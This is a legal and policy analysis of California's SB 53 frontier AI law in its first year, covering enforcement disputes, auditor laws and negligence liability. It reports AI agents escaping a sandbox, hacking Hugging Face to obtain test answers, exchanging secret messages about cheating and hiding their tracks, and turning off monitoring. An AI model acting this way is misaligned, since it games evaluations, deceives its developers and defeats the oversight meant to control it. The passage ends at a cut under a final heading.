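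The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. The group said it has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, no standard for how good those commitments must be, no way for an agency to update the law's scope, and no power to respond to an emergency. It also quoted Newsom's own assessment that the law "does a little, not enough".

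The group slightly overstated the second problem when it wrote that SB 53 contains no requirement to mitigate a catastrophic risk that a company has identified. A company must follow its own framework, so it must mitigate the risk if it has committed to safeguards there. But the company decides whether to make that commitment and can later withdraw it. As a remedy, the group proposed the June version of the RAISE Act, which required reasonable protections and banned the release of dangerous models. Hochul's amendments removed both provisions.

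Its argument about updating applies especially to Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise an outdated definition, while a federal law may stay unchanged for years. One definition that could become outdated is the threshold of 10^26 operations. Citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above it in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above the threshold is probably higher, because outsiders can't estimate the training compute of every model. But if developers keep making more capable models with less training compute, a threshold fixed by Congress could miss dangerous models long after the states would have lowered theirs.

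A federal law could also affect the duty of care without mentioning it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 each preserve whatever duties developers owe under other law, including negligence. If Congress adopted their disclosure rules and broadly overrode state law on frontier AI, developers could argue that the federal law also displaced negligence claims. Congress could prevent that by stating, as the three states did, that the new duties add to existing ones.

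## 2026: SB 53 in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As of early December, no enforcement action under it was publicly known, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) had not released an account of the incident reports it receives. Most of what outsiders know about the law's first year comes from two disputes about OpenAI. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, and in July, its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, but the claims he announced are based on older, more general laws.

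### What outsiders can see

Each large developer decides how specific its own framework is. OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework, which assigns models to risk levels and attaches safeguards to them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing the law. Until the state decides, a company can only guess how much detail would satisfy a court.

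No independent study of whether developers comply with SB 53 was known as of early December. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Reporters and a watchdog group did raise the first public question about compliance within six weeks of the law taking effect.

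The reports that companies send to the state are much harder to see. The law required OES to set up separate channels for incident reports and for large developers' internal-use assessments, according to the bill's digest as reproduced by the law firm Sidley. Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Before sharing reports with legislators or other agencies, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the law's text in the legal database CounselStack. CalMatters reported that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets.

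The first annual summary from OES is not due until 2027. Until then, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how many incidents, if any, developers reported in 2026.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's framework required at that risk level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

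OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and its internal advisers agreed with that conclusion. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

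The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company therefore could not show that the new one lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of SB 53 co-sponsor Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but they may hesitate to do that when the state is seeking a penalty. If the framework did not already mean what OpenAI says it meant, the clarification in the safety report in effect changed the framework, and OpenAI should have published the change as a revision, with a justification.

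The court would also have to decide whether to ask if the model actually had long-range autonomy or if OpenAI had honestly concluded that it did not. A company that writes its own test for danger will usually want to judge the result too, and it can write that into its framework.

The accusation is plausible but unproven on the public facts. OpenAI's concession that the text was ambiguous supports its claim that it acted in good faith, but also suggests that an outsider could fairly have read the text as the Midas Project did. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public decision on the complaint had followed by early December.

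### When a company weakens its own promises

Johnston's point about the low floor applies even more to a company that changes its promise before breaking it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a rewritten version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

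If the old pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company could have been fined up to $1 million for continuing development past the point where it had promised to pause, unless it had first changed the text. It could have done so at any time, because SB 53 does not require a company to ask the state's permission or warn anyone beforehand.

Removing a promise to pause is plainly a material change, so Anthropic would have had to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, by 26 March. The justification could have been that its competitors were not pausing. The Attorney General could have sued if the justification was missing or misleading, or if the company kept telling the public that the old pledge still applied, but not on the ground that the new policy was less safe. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum,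 describes the duty as keeping the published version "up to date". That is a good description, because the document must match the company's practice, but the practice can get worse.

SB 53 probably did not cover the pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Unless the compliance framework repeated the pledge, SB 53 did not require the company to keep it or to justify dropping it. The company still had to avoid misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Any developer can do the same, putting its cautious legal commitments in one document and its more ambitious promises in another.

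The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assesses nine leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 stops a large developer from abandoning its published framework, as Anthropic had hoped when it endorsed the bill, but it does not stop the developer from weakening that framework in response to competition.

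### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets.

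SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm that did not occur here. The agents did not cause death or injury by stealing or altering a frontier model's weights. OpenAI lost control of them, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. No catastrophic risk materialised either, because although the definition lists unsupervised cyberattacks, the damage was far below its $1 billion threshold.

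That leaves deception by a model, which has several elements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined most of them soon after the incident and concluded that it was unclear whether the law applied.

**Deception against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) later reported that several hundred agents had exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat, and described them as scheming to cover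 their tracks. The law covers only deception of the developer, so hiding from Hugging Face's security staff would not be enough, but secret messages about cheating on OpenAI's own test fit the wording much better.

**Getting around controls or monitoring.** The sandbox was a control, and the agents escaped from it. This element is the easiest to satisfy, as long as the agents used deception to escape or avoid detection.

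**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment but, as far as they knew, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" refers to the deceptive techniques. KQED's reading would exempt almost anything that goes wrong during a safety test, and companies often run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards during these tests.

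Another incident KQED described shows what the exclusion is for. In April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed test system and report back. The model did so, and the exclusion would cover any deception it used, because the researcher had asked for the escape. But the model then also found a way to reach the wider internet, and it is less clear whether the test was designed to elicit that.

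Arnold and Llerena thought **materially higher catastrophic risk** was the hardest element to satisfy. They argued that most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of what agents do, and that an incident with little financial loss and no injuries is far from mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. The counterargument is that the element concerns risk, not harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both at once. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

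On the facts now public, the incident probably satisfies every element except the last, which a court could decide either way. In July, a lawyer who knew less about the agents' messages could reasonably have advised OpenAI that it had no duty to report. That is a serious weakness in a reporting law, because the company had to understand the incident before it knew whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena made the same criticism, arguing that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so the law should not require companies to have it first.

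The 15-day deadline makes the problem worse. The law does not make clear whether the 15 days start when a developer discovers the event or when it learns enough to recognise the event as a critical safety incident. OpenAI's staff found evidence linking the attack to their own test on the weekend of 18 July, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. If that counts as discovering the incident, a report was due by 2 August or soon after. OpenAI published its fuller account on 26 August.

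A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported. Whether the company filed a report with OES is not public. Arnold and Llerena noted that even if it did, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials would not have learned from such a report how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, or whether the company had seen similar behaviour before.

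Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED that he still considered the law strong and had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, but that the work was not finished. Arnold and Llerena proposed changes including reports on model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, more information about unreleased models, and agency powers to investigate and update the rules. They argued that because a short report takes little work, it can cover a wide range of events, while the narrow definitions could remain for more burdensome disclosures.

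In August, OpenAI also asked for a stricter law, urging California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the proposed rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for compliance, but that they might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not afford such costs. SB 53 already limits most of its duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue, so the harm to small companies would depend on whether legislators kept that limit.

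### The Attorney General sues under other laws

The first lawsuit over the attack came on 29 September, when the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It used the state's Unfair Competition Law to bring a claim under California's computer crime law, and asked for an order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's systems. The group could not have sued for a breach of SB 53's safety duties, because the law gives private parties no right to do so, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explained. The claim it did bring faces a different difficulty, because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law normally have to show that they lost money or property, and the group says that to its knowledge no AI agent has hacked it.

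Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. He claimed that the company had violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He also claimed that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. None of the press coverage mentions a claim under SB 53.

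The remedies may be part of the reason. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek fines, but in this lawsuit he is also seeking court orders that would make OpenAI test its models safely and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he seeks are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the orders are the more important part of the case.

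SB 53 might also have been a poor fit for what Bonta wanted to prove. He alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, wrote that two of the central questions were whether the incident was foreseeable and whether OpenAI should have taken more precautions. Both concern care, which SB 53 covers only where a company has made a promise or a claim about its safety.

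By the time Bonta sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but it had told his investigators about more than 80 when they asked, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The public learned of the larger number from the lawsuit. These are the state's allegations, and the larger number does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks. SB 53 required OpenAI to report these losses of control only if someone was injured or a model deceived the company in the way the law describes.

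Some later incidents may come closer to SB 53's definition than the Hugging Face attack did. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, which Bonta noted in the complaint (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and turning off a monitor is an obvious way to subvert monitoring. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

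OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta's office complained that the company had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed the office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the July attack. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told her the case could lead to better monitoring. He said discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The parties could still settle before much of that evidence became public.

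### Carnegie's assessment

Singer and colleagues published their Carnegie report, a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, on 10 November, six days before Bonta sued. They defend the "trust but verify" approach that California's experts recommended in 2025. They think the case for such a law has become stronger because risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented. Their examples are models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

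That is good evidence of the risks but weak evidence that SB 53 revealed them. Hugging Face discovered and announced the July intrusion itself, and OpenAI then came forward. Reuters reported that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

The authors call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen the field of outside testing and assessment, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over developing their successors. They also identify decisions that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover and how officials should sort incident information. Sorting will matter more if legislators widen the reporting duty as Arnold and Llerena suggest, because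 OES could then receive dozens of reports from one company instead of a few.

The Carnegie report comes from people who know the law well, which also limits its independence. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was a lead writer of the 2025 report that inspired SB 53, and co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of that project. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who also worked on the Carnegie report, has moved to OES, the agency that receives the incident reports. They disclosed these moves. The moves don't make their advice wrong, but the public still lacks an evaluation of SB 53 by people who had no part in designing it.

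### Auditors without compulsory audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the independent assessment of AI systems. The laws regulate the people who carry out audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit to do business in California. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could leave readers with the mistaken impression that companies now have to hire auditors.

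From 1 January 2029, AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors to register with the Government Operations Agency before selling or carrying out an audit in California of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, take a job in which a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

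SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for assessors that meet the state's standards. According to Mondaq, an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm caused by AI. That may persuade some developers to pay for one, but a company worried about what an auditor would find can still decline.

The two laws therefore do not close the gap that legislators left when they removed compulsory audits from SB 53. Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect companies to "grade [their] own homework", much as her committee had argued in 2025, but frontier developers in California can still assess themselves. Illinois's law will require the large developers it covers to have an auditor from 2028, so some of them may have their promises checked anyway.

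Independence rules also leave one conflict of interest in place. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). An evaluator that depends on a few large clients has a reason not to upset them, even if it owns no shares in any of them. Financial auditors face the same problem, but they usually have far more potential clients, since only a handful of companies build frontier models.

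On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to bring forward some of the deadlines in both laws by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger rules and published their proposals on 18 November. Under these proposals, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. Companies would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

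SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a model. The proposal for state standards goes further in one respect, because SB 1047 left each developer to work out what reasonable care meant, with only non-binding state guidance.

None of the proposals had become law by early December. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports them, wrote in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature would return on 7 December and that the speaker of the Assembly had promised to make AI safety a priority. He thought a court challenge was a bigger threat to the plan than an attempt by Congress to override it. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has pledged to carry the proposals forward.

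## The duty of care that developers still owe under ordinary negligence law

SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place, so someone harmed by a frontier model in California can still sue its developer for negligence. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It covers more than the sale of a product, since a developer can also be negligent in how it runs a model in-house, protects the weights from theft or publishes them.

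The strength of a claim depends on how the harm came about. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe three cases in which they think a developer could plausibly be liable:

- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
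- A criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without reasonable safeguards.

The first case is the easiest for a plaintiff, because the company's own testing caused the harm. In the second, the developer might want to argue that the model acted on its own, but Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, rules out that defence. The third is the hardest, and it is the kind of case that would arise from the terrorist attacks SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

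### Duty to strangers

A developer generally owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, including people who are not its customers. But this duty mostly covers physical injury and property damage. In Ramakrishnan's example, a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, who has no negligence claim under current doctrine because the duty rarely extends to lost money or emotional distress. He wants courts to extend it to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The families of people killed in a catastrophe would not face this limit, but a shop that lost a month's trade in a blackout could probably recover nothing under the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*.

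The larger obstacle is that a criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant if the third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Developers' own warnings make it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. In 2025 OpenAI said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Ramakrishnan reports that in June 2026 the company said one of its models had reached that point.

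Foreseeable harm may not be enough to create a duty of care, however. Courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be socially undesirable, and have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and robs a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would blame the developer. He expects courts to limit the duty in some cases of misuse, but calls it indefensible to say that developers never owe one.

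*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes that a user who gets around a model's refusals would break the chain of causation only if the method was sophisticated, so a developer with weak safeguards could not use the defence. This rule would make it harder for the hypothetical developer whose refusals a tester defeated in two days to use the defence, though a court would still have to decide whether two days' work by an expert counts as sophisticated.

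### What the courts have decided so far

The main lawsuits against AI developers over physical harm concern chatbots and their users, and they have resolved little about what developers owe to people who don't use their products. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product for some claims because they concerned its design. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to produce an appeal ruling. A month later, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, which describes ChatGPT in those proceedings as a "software based service". If the court agrees, the plaintiffs may lose their product liability claims and depend more heavily on negligence.

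One of the California suits does involve a third party, Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusions about her. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate suit by the son's estate to continue. He decided only that the two cases were different enough to run side by side, and did not decide whether OpenAI owed the mother or the son a duty of care.

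A complaint from the same month would test the duty more directly. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account. An employee restored it the next day. She says she later told the company that he was stalking her, and that it promised action but took none. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

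If she can prove this, OpenAI knew about a particular dangerous user and a particular victim, and had already closed the account once. The victims of a terrorist who concealed his plans would usually have much less to rely on. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its defence to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

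### Proving carelessness and causation

A plaintiff who establishes a duty must then show what a careful developer would have done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points to emerging industry standards on adversarial testing, risk analysis and outside audits as a baseline. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat a failure to follow such standards as strong evidence of negligence. But the practices are new and only a few companies follow them, so the baseline could be low. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find the whole industry careless, but a plaintiff would need experts to explain what the industry should have done.

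A company's own records may be more useful evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the tugboat ruling to safety logs and risk assessments, and argues that a developer with access to them has a duty to act on them. In the stalking case, the alleged warning from OpenAI's system would be evidence of this kind.

Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone if the model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would save plaintiffs the cost of reconstructing a company's training process. It would help less after a biological attack if the model had only answered technical questions that a legitimate researcher might also ask.

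Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. After an attack with a pathogen, investigators might find that the attackers had used two chatbots, a modified open model and published papers. The hypothetical developer's study could not rule out that its model gave no help at all. On that evidence, a jury could reasonably doubt that the model was a substantial factor in the attack.

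According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a general awareness of danger may establish that a developer owed some duty, but it does not settle how a court should divide fault among the developer, the user and others. Dividing fault is harder with open models because a stranger may have removed the safeguards. Brookings observed that, under existing tort law as well as SB 1047, a jury could find it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights without restrictions.

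### How SB 53 could help a plaintiff

SB 53 does not let victims sue for breaches of its safety duties, but it requires companies to publish documents that a victim's lawyer can use. The lawyer can compare one developer's documents with its competitors'. If most large developers promise to test whether each new model could help someone create pathogens and one does not, its omission is evidence that it took less care than the others.

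Second, a plaintiff could use a developer's safety framework to show that the company broke its own rules. If the framework requires a month of biological testing before release and the company releases a model after a week, a jury could treat the framework as the company's own view of what reasonable care required. The company could answer that it had promised more than a careful developer would need to do, so the breach would be evidence of negligence but not proof.

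A violation of SB 53 might raise a presumption of negligence, but this is less certain. The presumption, known as negligence per se, applies only if the violation caused the injury, and a missing transparency report would rarely cause an attack. Skipping a test could meet this condition if the test would have revealed the danger and the developer's framework would then have required stronger safeguards. The families of people killed in a biological attack could reasonably argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent such deaths.

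A developer accused of negligence per se for violating SB 53 could reasonably reply that the doctrine usually borrows a standard that lawmakers chose, such as a speed limit, whereas under SB 53 developers write their own. A court might hesitate to presume that a developer was negligent for breaking an ambitious promise when a rival that promised nothing faces no presumption. Even if the court accepted the presumption, it would mainly help the plaintiff prove carelessness, and the court could still find that the developer owed no duty to protect strangers from a terrorist.

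There is also a serious argument that using frameworks this way would make them worse. If every specific promise can become evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that never runs a test has no alarming result for a plaintiff to find. SB 53 does not fully correct this, because it requires summaries of the assessments a company carried out under its framework and lets the company write the framework.

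A vague framework carries some risk for the company too, since a jury can ask why it promised less than its competitors. That risk disappears if all of their frameworks become vague. Even then, lawsuits can reveal what the published documents omit. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release a model before Google's. If the case reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to hand over records of that decision, which SB 53 would not require it to publish.

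### The limit on what a company can pay

Even a plaintiff who proves everything can collect only what the company has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose no more than $5 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. The fraction is the same for any probability p:

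(p × $5 billion) ÷ (p × $100 billion) = 1/20

Suppose that a precaution would halve the risk to 0.5 percent, preventing $500 million of expected harm. Under Hand's formula, a careful company would spend up to that amount on the precaution. A company that had to pay for the harm however careful it had been would save only $25 million in expected liability by taking it, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that.

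Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive, because if it takes the precaution and a court accepts this as reasonable care, it owes nothing for a catastrophe. The precaution then saves it the whole $50 million, which is twice the incentive but still only a tenth of what the precaution is worth to the public. The advantage also depends on plaintiffs proving carelessness. If they succeeded only half the time, the incentive would fall back to $25 million.

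Ramakrishnan uses a similar example to defend negligence. His developer is also worth $5 billion, but the possible harm is $200 billion. The company can spend $10 million to cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, $50 million to cut it to 0.5 percent, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1 percent. He concludes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive options. That is true, but the incentive is too weak to make the safest option worthwhile for the company. The cheapest option has an expected cost to the company of at most $60 million, including the 1 percent chance of losing its entire value, while the safest costs $200 million. A company that considered only its own money would reject the safest option, even though that option would prevent $1.8 billion more in expected harm than the cheapest.

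The largest developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so their limit is higher, but they still have one. Ramakrishnan's other example involves a trillion dollars of damage, and he notes that some possible harms would bankrupt any developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think unlimited liability is unfair, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. A manager deciding whether to release a model next month may give little weight to a verdict that distant.

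### Proposals to close the gap

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities (Harvard College, 2026). If the $5 billion company had to carry $20 billion in coverage, victims could collect $25 billion, a quarter of the $100 billion loss. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safety work and charge careless developers more.

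AI catastrophes are hard to insure because insurers set prices from past losses, and there are no records of such catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but that "catastrophic risks are another story". The paper favours making developers alone liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, without proof of fault but only up to a limit. A limit would make the risk easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it.

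Weil's most distinctive proposal is to use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make companies pay for catastrophic risk when they cause smaller accidents. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a release carries a 10 percent chance of a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. A $5 billion company could not pay $95 billion of the larger loss, so the expected unpaid harm is $9.5 million. Because the smaller accident happens only one time in ten, the court would have to add $95 million in punitive damages to make the company bear that risk.

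The result depends on the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which nobody can check. A court that used 1 in 1,000 would award $950 million. Current law also greatly limits punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Companies could also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, which would deprive the public of early warnings. Weil accepted this concern in a discussion of the same post. He proposed basing the award largely on how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This is sensible, but the court would then have to estimate a second quantity.

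Weil also supports strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is one of the hardest parts of a negligence claim.

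Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its model does, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A developer liable for every overdose might train its model to refuse ordinary questions about safe doses of medicine. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should subsidise AI work that benefits others. But a general subsidy would not change the company's decision about the medicine question, because the company would receive the subsidy either way and refusing to answer would still reduce its liability. For catastrophes, strict liability also leaves the $5 billion limit in place, and it removes the reward for care that made negligence twice as effective in the example above. Strict liability therefore has the greatest advantage where carelessness is hard to prove and the company can afford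 to pay.

Safe harbours would protect a developer from some claims if it met an agreed standard. A panel summarised in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed them among six tools for governing AI. They could reduce developers' fear that careful testing will only produce evidence for plaintiffs. But a company that had met the standard would gain nothing in court by doing more, and if the standard only required publishing a plan, as in Illinois's SB 3444, the company could qualify with very little effort. Courts normally treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, and van der Merwe and colleagues urge legislatures to be cautious about changing that.

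These scholars disagree mainly about how much to expect of lawsuits. Weil wants liability to be the centre of AI governance because it makes developers bear the risks they create. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it should support regulation that applies before harm occurs, and Ramakrishnan's later article calls such regulation urgent. Using an economic model of AI products, Chen et al. find that a well-designed liability rule can handle ordinary risks efficiently, but direct regulatory limits can work better for extreme ones. Their result does not show that any particular regulation would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) considered it uncertain how well legal and policy measures would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so they surveyed 24 U.S.-based experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

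### What SB 1047's care duty would have eased

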